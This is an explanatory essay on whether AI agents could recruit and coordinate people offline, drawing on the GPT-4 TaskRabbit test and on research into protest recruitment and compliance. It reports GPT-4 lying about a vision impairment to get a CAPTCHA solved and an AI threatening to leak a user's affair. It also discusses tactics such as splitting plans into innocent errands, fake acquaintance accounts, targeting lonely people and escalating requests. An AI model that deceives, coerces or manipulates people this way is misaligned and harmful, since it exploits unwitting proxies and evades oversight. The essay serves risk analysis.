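# Could AI agents recruit and coordinate people to act for them in the physical world?

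## What it means for an AI agent to act through people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. It has no body, so a machine or a person has to do any offline work its goal requires, such as making a delivery or photographing a building. People began to discuss publicly whether an agent could find people and get them to do such work in 2023, when OpenAI described a test of GPT-4, then its newest language model.

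OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, early access to GPT-4, and the group tested whether the model could copy itself onto new servers and gather resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one episode from the test. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs, and asked for the solution to a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then sent the solution.

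Press reports presented this as a machine spontaneously hiring a human, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recall in *AI Finds A Way*. The full transcript, which the testers later released as ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, does not support that reading, because the opening prompt included the sentence "Your task is to hire a human." The prompt also supplied a working TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. The testers had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher clicked and typed as the model instructed and described each page to it in text.

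Within those limits, the model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the site's list and sent the login details for the account it wanted with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The worker had the account ready about 15 minutes after the first greeting. Then the plan stalled, because 2Captcha's own login page showed a CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the chat and sent a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker asked the model whether it was a robot only after the page showed a second puzzle. That puzzle had timed out by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run before GPT-4 had logged in.

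Dharna and colleagues conclude that the researchers suggested and arranged the hiring, but that the lie was the model's own choice. That seems right, with two qualifications. First, the researchers had already given the model a false name in the prompt, so the lie continued a disguise they had started. Second, the worker took the job for money and had already made the account and solved one puzzle when the question came up, so the lie secured only one more solution.

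AI agents now hire people in practice, not only in tests. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people.

### Agents, principals and proxies

An agent's principal is the person or organization it is supposed to work for. A proxy is a person who carries out an action in the world on the agent's behalf, knowingly or not. Krook's term, "tasker", suits someone the agent hires through a labor platform, but many proxies would not think of themselves as workers. Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, imagines an agent that needs its principal's Social Security number while the principal is in a meeting. The agent has learned from old messages that the principal's mother knows the number and usually picks up the phone, so it calls her. The mother is a proxy even though she has not installed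 or agreed to anything.

An unwitting proxy is someone who does not know the real purpose of the task, or does not know that an AI set it. This can be harmless. Bhatt also mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Any employee who thought the caller was an ordinary customer was an unwitting proxy.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, treats an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, meaning everything around the model that feeds it information and carries out its commands. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the principal, the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. By this definition, the researcher who clicked the buttons and rewrote a line of reasoning in the TaskRabbit run was part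 of H. GPT-4 and the researcher recruited the worker together, so the result should be attributed to both.

A proxy does not always end up serving the principal's goal. Krook distinguishes cases where the user wants a harmful result from cases where the agent departs from a legitimate instruction, and adds a third, where an outsider plants instructions in text the agent reads (a "prompt injection"). All three may look the same to the proxy.

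### Four ways to get a person to act

An agent can get people to act for it through pay, persuasion, deception or pressure. Pay is the simplest, and Krook sees it as the advantage that an agent with a credit card has over a chatbot, which can only talk.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, and its definitions also apply fairly well to people. Persuasion uses arguments or framing, without lies or threats, to make the target prefer the requested action. Deception relies on a false account of the situation. Coercion threatens or imposes a penalty, and the target complies to avoid it. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair.

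These methods require different skills. To deceive someone, an agent has to work out what that person cannot check and then keep its story consistent. GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment was well chosen because a stranger in a chat window could not check it. But the claim was a single sentence, so we can't tell from the run whether GPT-4 could have kept up a false story for a week.

Not all researchers divide influence into the same categories. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) both use "persuasion" as the umbrella term for rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, and manipulation, which gets around that scrutiny. Deception is a special case of manipulation. This scheme covers influence that contains no false statement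 but exploits a bias or a weak moment, such as playing on a lonely person's guilt, which a fourfold division handles badly. The narrower sense of persuasion is still more useful for asking whether an agent can get things done through people, because it separates honest reasons from lies, which can stop working when somebody checks them.

In practice, agents can combine these means. The TaskRabbit run used both pay and deception, and *Inter-Agent Influence* suggests that a threat may work better with a justification that lets the target feel reasonable about giving in.

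### What the proxy knows

A proxy may know that an AI is asking, may know the task but mistake the agent for a human customer or employer, or may know neither the purpose nor the source of the request. The TaskRabbit worker understood the task but believed that Mary wanted it done. After the remark about eyesight, the worker was also wrong about the reason.

A person can knowingly accept a job from an AI agent without knowing what the job is for. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found that workers on the marketplace they studied see the task description but not the aim behind it, and cannot reliably tell whether the employer is a human or an AI. An agent can keep workers from learning its aim without lying to them, by dividing the work. Krook describes plans that an agent splits into errands, each legal and unremarkable, so that no individual sees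 enough to become suspicious. A criminal court would also consider how much each person knew.

People can learn more about what they are involved in while they work. The closest human parallel is the money mule, a person who transfers funds for somebody else, often a criminal. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts mules into the unwitting, who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner; the witting, who ignore warning signs; and the complicit, who know their role. Witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, so a recruiter does not necessarily lose an unwitting helper who begins to suspect the truth.

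### The steps of the job

Suppose a principal wants to know whether a public notice is still hanging outside the town hall in each of ten towns, and asks an agent to get a photograph from each. The task is neither harmful nor secret, but it still takes seven steps, and the GPT-4 run covered some of them much better than others.

| Step | Ten photographs of a notice | The GPT-4 run |
|---|---|---|
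| Find people | Look for somebody in or near each town | The model chose one worker from the site's list |
| Reach them | Send a message that gets an answer | The site's chat window |
| Move them to act | Offer a fee, or explain why the notice matters | An offer of $20 |
| Give instructions | State the address, the deadline and what must be legible | Login details to use, and what to send back |
| Check the work | Compare each picture with the place and the date | An attempt to log in, which met a CAPTCHA |
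| Keep them | Ask the same people again next month | Two more requests, the first after a researcher's hint; a good review and a 10% tip |
| Coordinate several | Replace whoever drops out and get all ten pictures in on time | Did not arise |

Recruitment is the period from first contact with a person to that person's first action. It gets most of the attention, but it is probably the easiest part on a labor platform, because the site has already gathered people who want work and has a way to pay them. An agent that had to find ten willing strangers without such a site or any money would face a very different problem.

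An agent without a body has trouble checking whether a task was done. Zhu and Cai insist that verification must compare the observed state of the world with the goal, rather than ask the model whether it thinks it succeeded. But an agent that acts through people also observes the world largely through them. A photograph of the notice could be a year old, or show a different town hall. The agent can send a second person to check on the first, but that costs more and leaves it with two reports to weigh. Bhatt also warns that people who receive too many requests start to answer carelessly.

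Coordination varies even more from job to job. The ten photographs do not depend on one another, so if the person in one town never turns up, the principal still gets nine pictures. If ten people had to arrive at the same place at the same hour, or each had to wait for the previous person to finish, one absence could make the whole job fail. An agent's ability to place ten separate orders is therefore only weak evidence that it can run a team of ten.

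### Can they, would they, and would anyone notice?

Agents' capability to do all this is separate from their propensity to do it unasked. The blog post *evals narrow and wide* (2025) defines capability as what a model can do under ideal prompting, and propensity as how likely it is to do the same thing unprompted. If a model cannot do something dangerous, restricting its tools may be enough. If it can and is inclined to, safety depends entirely on its training and on monitoring.

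The TaskRabbit test measured GPT-4's capability. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes explained that her team at ARC wanted an upper bound on what the model might soon manage, so they did the web browsing it couldn't do itself and sometimes corrected mistakes that further training could plausibly remove. This is a sensible way to look for danger early, but it means the run is no evidence about whether GPT-4 would have thought of hiring anybody. It is some evidence about whether GPT-4 would lie, though only a single instance from a model already operating under a false name. Barnes adds that a model that does not complete a task may be unable to do it or may be refusing, which makes failures harder to interpret.

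Whether anyone would notice an AI agent acting through people depends less on the agent than on the people and systems around it. The TaskRabbit worker was suspicious enough to ask whether the client was a robot, but accepted the answer. Records can also fail to reveal an agent. Mehta and Deshkumar could tell which jobs came through a programmatic channel, which lets software post and manage jobs without using the web pages. But a human can also post through such a channel, and an automated browser can pass for a person on the ordinary site.

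No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Research on protest and other costly collective action shows what moves people when other people ask, but not whether a request from software moves them as much. Cases of human recruiters who directed strangers by message establish that the recruiter need not be present. Most of these cases come from investigations, so recruiters who failed early or were never caught are mostly missing. Experiments on AI persuasion can isolate the effect of the AI's words by using a comparison group, though the outcome measured is often an opinion or a small act. Job listings show what posters wanted and offered, but not who was behind them or, in many cases, whether anybody did the work.

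Field trials come closest to real cases because they run the whole chain from goal to action. But as Zhu and Cai caution, demonstrating a capability does not establish how often the system succeeds. Interpreting a trial also requires knowing how much the organizers helped at each step. Reports of people who acted on a chatbot's encouragement show that some will accept serious consequences when they do so. The reports don't show how often this happens, since nobody counts the conversations that led to no action. Encouraging a user's plan is also different from recruiting someone for the agent's own plan.

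## How people are recruited into costly collective action

Sociologists have studied recruitment most closely in protest movements, whose members give up time, and sometimes safety, for no pay. The sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied the American civil rights movement, distinguished the cost of an action (the time, money and energy it takes) from its risk (the dangers a person expects from it). Signing a petition is low in both. A demonstration may take a whole day but usually carries little risk. Helping Black residents of Mississippi register to vote in 1964 was high in both.

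An AI agent with a budget can hire somebody to photograph a notice. Research on protest is more relevant to jobs that money can't easily buy, or to an agent that has no money. Its best-known finding, from many studies since about 1980, is that people mostly join movements through others they already know. Scholars had long assumed that isolated people were the likeliest to join. The finding looks bad for an AI agent, which starts with no such acquaintances. How much that matters depends on what acquaintances contribute, and the studies don't fully agree about this.

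### From sympathy to turning up

On 29 October 1983, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against NATO's plan to station cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed 114 residents of a town near Amsterdam by telephone before and after the demonstration. In their 1987 paper, they divide participation into four steps, with some people dropping out at each one. A person has to sympathize with the cause, hear about the event, want to go, and manage to go.

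| Step | Share of all residents | Share of the previous group | People needed for 100 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathized with the cause | about 74% | | 1,850 |
| Also heard from the campaign | about 60% | 81% | 1,500 |
| Also wanted to go | about 10% | 17% | 250 |
| Went | about 4% | 40% | 100 |

The last column shows how many people are needed at each step to get 100 demonstrators. If 4% of residents go, that takes a population of 100 / 0.04 = 2,500, and the other shares give the remaining numbers. An organizer who already knows who sympathizes has to reach about 1,500 people, because about one in 15 of the sympathizers who heard from the campaign went. An organizer who can't tell sympathizers from everyone else has to reach about 2,000.

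These figures are rough. In a sample of 114, 4% is only four or five people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and producing 100 demonstrators could take a population of 1,000 to 10,000. The national turnout of 550,000, slightly under 4% of the Dutch population, suggests that the estimate is not far off. But this case was unusually favorable, with a popular and widely publicized cause. An unknown sender asking for help with an obscure project would probably lose more people.

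An AI agent is well equipped to reach people, as it can write 1,500 individual messages at very little cost. Reaching people is also indispensable, since none of the people the Dutch organizers failed to reach took part (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010). But the campaign lost relatively few sympathizers by failing to reach them. Five out of six of those it reached did not want to go, and more than half of those who did want to go stayed at home.

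Acquaintances helped at several of these steps. *Networks and Mobilizing Structures*, a reading list for a University of Wisconsin–Madison sociology course, summarizes the Dutch study as finding that network ties were the strongest predictor both of hearing about the demonstration and of deciding to go. Ties may also help people who intend to go follow through. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) explains that people in a network are more likely to be held to their promises. For example, someone who has told three friends to expect them on the bus has a reason to turn up that someone who clicked "yes" in a message lacks.

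Few researchers have followed the whole process, because they would have to find people before the event and question them again after it. Van Laer (2017) did so in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, with 2,100 potential and actual participants in a national climate demonstration in Belgium. Networks and concern about the issue played distinct roles at different stages, which supports treating recruitment as a series of separate problems, where a recruiter who is good at one may be poor at the next.

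### What makes a sympathizer willing

Klandermans distinguishes consensus mobilization, which is winning people over to a cause, from action mobilization, which is getting those who already agree to act. A recruiter who can find existing sympathizers may be able to skip the first task. This is one reason we can learn more about recruitment from experiments that measure how AI messages affect existing supporters than from experiments on opinions alone.

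Grievances are common but protest is rare, so agreement with a cause doesn't by itself explain who acts. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans review evidence on several factors that distinguish the aggrieved people who do. One is efficacy, the belief that joint action can change things. The more effective people think a protest will be, the more likely they are to take part. Another is anger on behalf of a group. They also emphasize identification with the group, which creates an "inner obligation" to behave as a good member would.

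An agent could probably increase people's sense of efficacy by explaining how a decision gets made and why 40 letters might change it, or by reporting how many people have already agreed to write. It would have a harder time creating a sense of obligation, which comes from belonging to a group. An outsider can remind nurses that they are nurses, but colleagues on the same ward can do that and also notice who didn't come.

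Most of this evidence is correlational, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans acknowledge. People may join organizations because they feel effective, or come to feel effective because they joined. Laboratory experiments can separate cause from effect, but they typically measure students' stated intentions, and in the Dutch figures many people who intended to take part did not. So there is good reason to think these factors matter, but much less reason to think that a recruiter who raised people's sense of efficacy would get a proportionate rise in turnout.

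### Who went to Mississippi

The best evidence on how people are recruited into dangerous action comes from Freedom Summer. In this 1964 project, civil rights organizations brought volunteers, mostly white Northern students, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in Freedom Schools. Within days of the first volunteers' arrival, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers.

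McAdam found the volunteers' detailed application forms and, in a 1986 paper, compared two groups of applicants, 720 who went and 241 who withdrew. This comparison is much better than most studies of activists can make, because both groups had applied for the same project and answered the same questions before anyone knew who would go. The form also asked applicants to name people who should receive news of their summer, so McAdam could see who was connected to whom.

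About a quarter of these applicants dropped out. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. The two groups differed little in conviction. McAdam concluded in his later book on the project that "attitudes dispose people to action; social structures enable them to act" (quoted in Milan 2017, *Activism and social linkages*).

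Everyone in the comparison had felt strongly enough to apply, so their attitudes differed too little to explain much about who went. The study therefore doesn't show that conviction is unimportant. Among these applicants, those with friends in the project were more likely to go through with it. Part of that difference could reflect earlier activism, since people who had done more civil rights work also had more chances to make such friends.

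Evidence from secret organizations supports the same conclusion. Donatella della Porta used trial records and 28 interviews to study about 1,200 Italian left-wing terrorists. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list, her main finding was that people were more likely to join if they had belonged to networks that already tended to use violence in politics. Trust matters more in such a group than in a march, because one unreliable member can send the rest to prison and a stranger who proposes a crime by message could be a police officer.

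### Who does the asking

Strangers seem to have a better chance of recruiting people into ordinary protest. Alan Schussman and Sarah Soule (2005) analyzed a large 1990 survey of political participation in the United States and found that being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of whether someone had protested. This seems to favor AI agents, which can ask a great many people.

But their result does not show what happens when an unknown sender asks. Organizers tend to approach people they expect to say yes, such as members of sympathetic groups, so part of the difference between people who were asked and people who were not probably existed beforehand. Who asks also matters. Walgrave and Wouters (2014) write in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* that people comply with requests from those they know because they value the relationship and want to conform. On that account,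 much of a request's force comes from the damage a refusal would do to the friendship. Refusing a piece of software does no such damage, unless the user has become attached to it.

The asker may not have to be a close friend. Chaeyoon Lim (2008), using data from the same survey, found little evidence that close friends and relatives (strong ties) recruit activists better than loose acquaintances (weak ties) do. Ties formed in civic associations were more effective than others at recruiting protesters, while ties between neighbors helped recruit people for community activities but not for other kinds of activity. Lim concludes that the content of a relationship and the identity two people share matter more than how close they are.

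McAdam's and Lim's results are compatible if closeness matters more as the danger rises. Lim's survey covered mostly safe activities, for which it may be enough that the asker belongs to the same group, such as a tenants' association. The summer in Mississippi that McAdam studied required more than shared membership. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, the agent's main handicap in everyday causes is that it belongs to no group, and its lack of close friends becomes serious mainly in risky ones.

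### Ties that hold people back

Almost everybody also has ties to people outside a movement, who can object to their joining. In 1993, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the Freedom Summer applications to work out which ties mattered. They argue that a person joins when four conditions hold: somebody tries to recruit them, they link the action to an identity they care about, the people who sustain that identity support the link, and nobody important to their other identities strongly objects.

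A recruiter may convince a student that going to Mississippi is what a Christian should do, and her friends at church may agree, but she may still stay at home if her parents are frightened and forbid it. When McAdam and Paulsen allowed for several influences at once, they found that a strong identification reinforced by organizational or personal ties predicted who went. Neither organizational membership nor a strong tie to another volunteer was enough by itself to predict participation.

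James Kitts (2000) likewise treats social ties as able to inhibit participation as well as promote it. This creates a problem for any remote recruiter, who doesn't see the recruit's later conversations with family, who may ask who the recruiters are and why they can't come in person. An agent could prepare its recruit for such questions, but it couldn't easily reassure the family directly, especially if they learned it was an AI.

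Ties also affect who stays. Oegema and Klandermans (1994) studied sympathizers who lost interest or never acted during a later petition campaign in the Dutch peace movement. The best-connected people were the least likely to leave. An agent that recruits 50 people separately, each of whom knows only the agent, therefore gets a group with few ties to keep people in it.

### Joining without friends, and believing afterwards

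Some people join a movement without knowing anyone in it. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson (1980) compared recruitment across different movements and found that most drew the majority of their recruits through existing relationships. In Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow had studied in America, about four in five recruits came this way. The biggest exception was Hare Krishna, whose members mainly approached strangers in public places.

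Snow and colleagues explain the exception by the communal life Hare Krishna demanded, which left little room for outside relationships. Members who have cut off their old friends can't recruit them, so they have to look for strangers. Those who respond tend to have few competing commitments, which Snow and colleagues call structural availability. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* contrasts this idea, which is common in the sociology of religion, with political researchers' view that movements grow through dense networks. In the religious case, people are open to recruitment because they lack a substantial network.

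This is probably the most favorable finding for an AI agent in the older literature. It is also uncomfortable, because it means that a recruiter with no friends to draw on can most easily recruit people who are lonely and unattached. Hare Krishna recruiters, though, were physically present, so they could invite a stranger to a meal the same evening and surround that person with new friends within days. An AI agent could talk with someone at any hour, but it would have to find other people to host the meals and provide company in person.

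A suddenly imposed grievance, such as an accident or an unexpected threat to people's rights, can also make them look for a way to act before any friend has asked. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1995) found that the American animal rights movement had used shocking images to attract strangers, whereas the antinuclear protesters they studied relied more on existing networks. An agent that monitored the news could find and contact people soon after a grievance arose.

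Recruiters can sometimes bring in people who do not yet believe in the cause. Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists for *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008) and found that almost half had not held clear pro-life views when they first became involved, and roughly a quarter had considered themselves pro-choice. Typically, someone they knew invited them to an event during a period of change in their lives, such as a move or the start of college, and their convictions developed as they took part.

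Munson's interviews complicate the Dutch funnel, which starts with sympathy. People can skip that step if the first request is easy enough and comes from somebody they like. Munson relied on people's memories of what they once believed, and converts may exaggerate how much their views changed. Even so, his evidence weakens the idea that an agent must win an argument before it can get any help. The case for personal ties still holds, because the people he interviewed were usually invited through one. Psychologists have separately tested whether a small first favor makes a larger one more likely.

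### Why news travels further than risky behavior

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why loose acquaintances can be more useful than close friends. If Ann is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla will probably meet, so close friends tend to form clusters in which everybody hears the same things. A tie that connects two separate clusters is therefore nearly always weak. Granovetter interviewed people in a Boston suburb who had found jobs through a contact. Only 17% said they had been seeing that contact often, while 56% said occasionally and 28% rarely.

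An agent that wants to spread information therefore needs only one loose contact in each cluster, because the members will pass it on to each other. But Granovetter also observed that people's trust in a leader depends heavily on whether somebody they know can vouch for that leader, so people who hear about a plan may still not trust whoever is behind it.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy distinguish simple contagions from complex ones. A simple contagion, such as news or a cold, can spread through a single contact, while a complex contagion requires contact with several people who have already adopted the behavior. They give four reasons why costly or risky behavior may spread as a complex contagion: it may be worth doing only if others do it too, a claim is more credible from several sources, a novel act seems more legitimate once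 several people have done it, and excitement builds in groups.

Suppose people stand in a ring, each knows the two nearest people on each side, and each will act only after two acquaintances have acted. If persons 1 and 2 start, person 3 joins because he knows both of them. Person 4 then joins because he knows persons 2 and 3, and the behavior continues to spread around the ring. If person 1 also knows person 50, on the far side, news would reach person 50 at once, but he wouldn't act on it because he has heard from only one participant. For the behavior to spread directly between two groups, they need several overlapping ties, called a wide bridge.

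This is a mathematical model, and real people do not all wait for exactly two others. But it illustrates a weakness in an agent's natural way of working, which is to contact many people who don't know one another. If an agent writes to 50 strangers in 50 towns, each receives an unfamiliar request that nobody else confirms. If it writes to 50 members of the same cycling club, they can ask one another whether they are going, and each person who agrees confirms the request for the rest. These conversations can also ruin the plan, because one member who finds out that the request came from a machine can tell the other 49.

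An agent could try to get around the problem by using accounts that pose as several people who know one another. This would supply the missing confirmation, at least online. The deception becomes harder to maintain once recruits want to meet the others or turn out to have acquaintances in common.

### How one person can stop a crowd

Recruiters often need people to act together, and then each person's decision depends on everybody else's. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must have joined before that person will. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has, while a threshold of 30 means waiting for 30 others.

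In his example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window but nobody follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

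An observer would probably call one crowd a mob and the other peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. So a crowd's success or failure is not good evidence of how willing its members were. Likewise, if an agent in a field trial invites people to an event and hardly anybody comes, they may have been unmoved, or many might have come if one more person had.

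The model also suggests that paying one person might be enough to start a riot. In the crowd that failed, a hired newcomer who rioted regardless of what others did would bring the number of rioters to two. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, making four, and the rest would follow. An AI agent cannot join the crowd itself, but it could pay somebody to. However, nobody knows other people's thresholds in advance, and thresholds change with the weather, the police presence and who else is there.

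A recruiter may also influence how many others people expect to take part. Suppose an agent tells each of the 100 people that 60 are coming. The 61 people with a threshold of 60 or less now have reason to go, so the claim could come true because people believed it. But if only 40% of those who intend to go manage it, as in the Dutch study, about 24 arrive, and those who wanted more people there have reason to leave. The agent has also lost the credibility it would need to try again.

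Later models put such chains of influence inside networks, where people respond mainly to those they know. *The Structure and Dynamics of Movement Participation* (1997) uses such a model to explain how voluntary action among interdependent people can grow into a cascade without selective incentives, which are rewards for those who take part or penalties for those who don't. So in principle a recruiter without money could start a large cascade, but doing so deliberately depends on details of the network that an outsider rarely sees.

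### A recruiter with no friends, body or reputation

The findings on danger are the strongest evidence against an AI agent's ability to recruit alone. Volunteers who went to Mississippi had more ties to other participants than those who withdrew, and the Italian underground drew recruits from violent networks. An agent can't vouch for itself or share the risk, and few people would feel they had let it down by staying at home. If it needs ten strangers to do something dangerous together for no pay, most of this literature suggests it will fail.

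The obstacles are smaller when a request asks little of people and carries little risk. Lim's results suggest that the asker need not be close to the recruit, and Munson's that the recruit need not yet believe in the cause. The Dutch figures imply that a low success rate can be tolerable when messages cost almost nothing, provided there are enough sympathizers and the agent isn't blocked as a spammer first. An agent that wants 100 people to write to a planning office could still succeed if 1,400 others didn't respond, but one that needs a particular locksmith can't make up for a refusal by asking more people.

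In all these studies a human did the asking, so an agent that people know is software might be worse or better at recruiting them. Some people may distrust it more than they would a human stranger, and others may find it easier to deal with.

An agent could also recruit through existing groups. Anthony Oberschall's idea of "bloc recruitment", which *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* traces to the early 1970s, is that movements draw most of their participants from such groups. An agent that persuades the leader of a choir or a union branch may get 20 people who trust one another and will notice who is missing. The members would respond to a friend's request, and may not know that an agent was behind it. But the agent would depend on the leader's standing in the group and willingness to risk it for a machine's plan.

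## How small commitments lead to larger ones

Commitment escalation is the process by which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to accept a larger one. A recruiter can use it when people would refuse the larger request if it came first. Someone who has photographed a notice outside a town hall may agree next month to ask a clerk about it, and later to speak at a council meeting. This process looks like a possible substitute for the friendships an AI agent lacks, since the agent can build up a history with a stranger one message at a time.

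A series of requests can make people more willing to help, or only identify those who were already willing. Suppose an agent starts with 100 volunteers and loses a fifth of those remaining at each of ten increasingly demanding requests. About 11 people complete the tenth. They may have been willing to do it from the start, in which case the earlier requests only identified them. That would still be useful to an agent that doesn't need the other 89, but the series would gain it no help from anyone who would have refused the tenth request if asked it first. Researchers can distinguish these effects by also making the large request to a randomly assigned comparison group that never received the small one.

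### Why people might keep going

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. Someone who signs a petition against litter may conclude that she is the sort of person who cares about litter. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions clash with their beliefs, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the beliefs.

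Vaidis and colleagues (2024) coordinated a large replication of a standard dissonance experiment, in which students write an essay against their own opinion. The students' opinions moved toward what they had written. But stressing that the students were free to refuse made no reliable difference, although dissonance theory predicts that it should. So acting can shift people's views, but the reason is less clear than in textbook accounts.

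People may also continue because of what they have already spent, which economists call a sunk cost. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) arranged for a university theater to give a discount to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. Those who paid the full $15 went to about four of the first five plays, and those who paid less went to just over three. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. An agent that relied on past effort to keep a recruit involved might therefore have only a few months before that effort stopped mattering.

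Working for a cause also introduces people to new companions, whom they would disappoint by leaving. Quitting can also come to mean losing a job, a circle of friends or protection from arrest. What people have already put in is gone whether they stay or quit, but they can avoid these further losses by staying, so it can be rational to continue. An agent could appeal to self-image, consistency and past effort through messages alone, but it could not supply companions that way.

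### A large sign on a small lawn

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on small requests in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In the first experiment, a researcher phoned women in Palo Alto, California, claimed to represent a consumer group and asked eight questions about household soap. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list every product in the house. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the second call.

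Two more groups helped explain the difference. In one, women agreed to answer questions that the caller never asked, and 33% later accepted the visit. In the other, women only heard about the organization, and 28% accepted. Familiarity with the caller therefore accounts for little of the effect, and doing the small task seems to have mattered more than agreeing to do it. But each group had only 36 women, and the experiment measured only what people said they would allow, since no men came to look in the cupboards.

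In the second experiment, unlike the first, the two requests came from different people. One researcher went door to door with a small request, and about two weeks later another asked residents to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom the first researcher had asked to display a small sign about safe driving. Other first requests raised agreement to about 47%, including signing a petition to keep California beautiful, which differed from the lawn sign request in both subject and task.

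Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who help once may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. If so, a recruiter could benefit from a commitment that somebody else obtained. For example, an agent could skip the first request by looking for people who had already signed a related petition.

### What later experiments found

Psychologists now call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. For *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2019), Malgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dariusz Dolinski repeated the experiment as closely as they could. In 2003, the small request increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general.

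Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find a modest effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) puts the correlation between receiving a small request first and accepting the large one at 0.17 even under the best conditions, which include a prosocial topic. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 comparisons involving requests to help, volunteer or give, and found an average difference of 0.44 standard deviations. In the lawn experiment, 17% of people agreed to the sign without a smaller request first, and 76% agreed after one. Starting from the same 17%, the 1984 figure implies that about 27% would agree after a small request, and the 2024 figure implies about 31%.

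Even the 2024 estimate covers only part of what a recruiter would need. Ferguson and colleagues included only studies that measured the second act in the same session as the first, to prevent other events from interfering. An agent would usually work over days or weeks, and other events would certainly interfere in that time.

They also looked at harmful acts, which matter more for the worrying cases. They found no reliable evidence, under any conditions, that doing something bad makes people do more bad things. On average, people who had behaved badly helped more afterwards, as if to make up for it. In experiments that gave people a chance to misbehave, those who had just done something good misbehaved slightly more, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A good deed could therefore have the opposite effect from the one a recruiter wants. Overall, laboratory evidence gives fair support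 to the idea that small favors lead to larger ones, but much less support to the idea that crimes escalate in the same way.

Whether people do more after a first act may depend on how they think about it. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review, concludes that people tend to continue when they connect the act with their values, and to ease off, an effect called moral licensing, when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. An agent that sent its volunteers a tally of completed tasks might therefore discourage them from continuing. Being observed also seems to matter. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* combines 115 experiments and finds licensing mainly among people who knew that somebody was watching.

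Starting with an excessive request also works. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, the recruiter accepts the refusal and then makes the smaller request they intended all along. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing to the request and 0.08 with carrying it out. The effect is not far below the 1984 figure for starting with a small request, even though the person refuses at first. Self-perception can't explain that result, and Dolinski (2009) reports findings that also challenge it as an explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect.

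### Thirty switches

The psychologist Stanley Milgram carried escalation much further, and used orders instead of requests. In his *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 40 men answered an advertisement for a study of memory at Yale University and were paid $4.50 for coming. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice of the experimenter the "learner", who sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, the experimenter told the teacher to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner an electric shock, and to move up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15.

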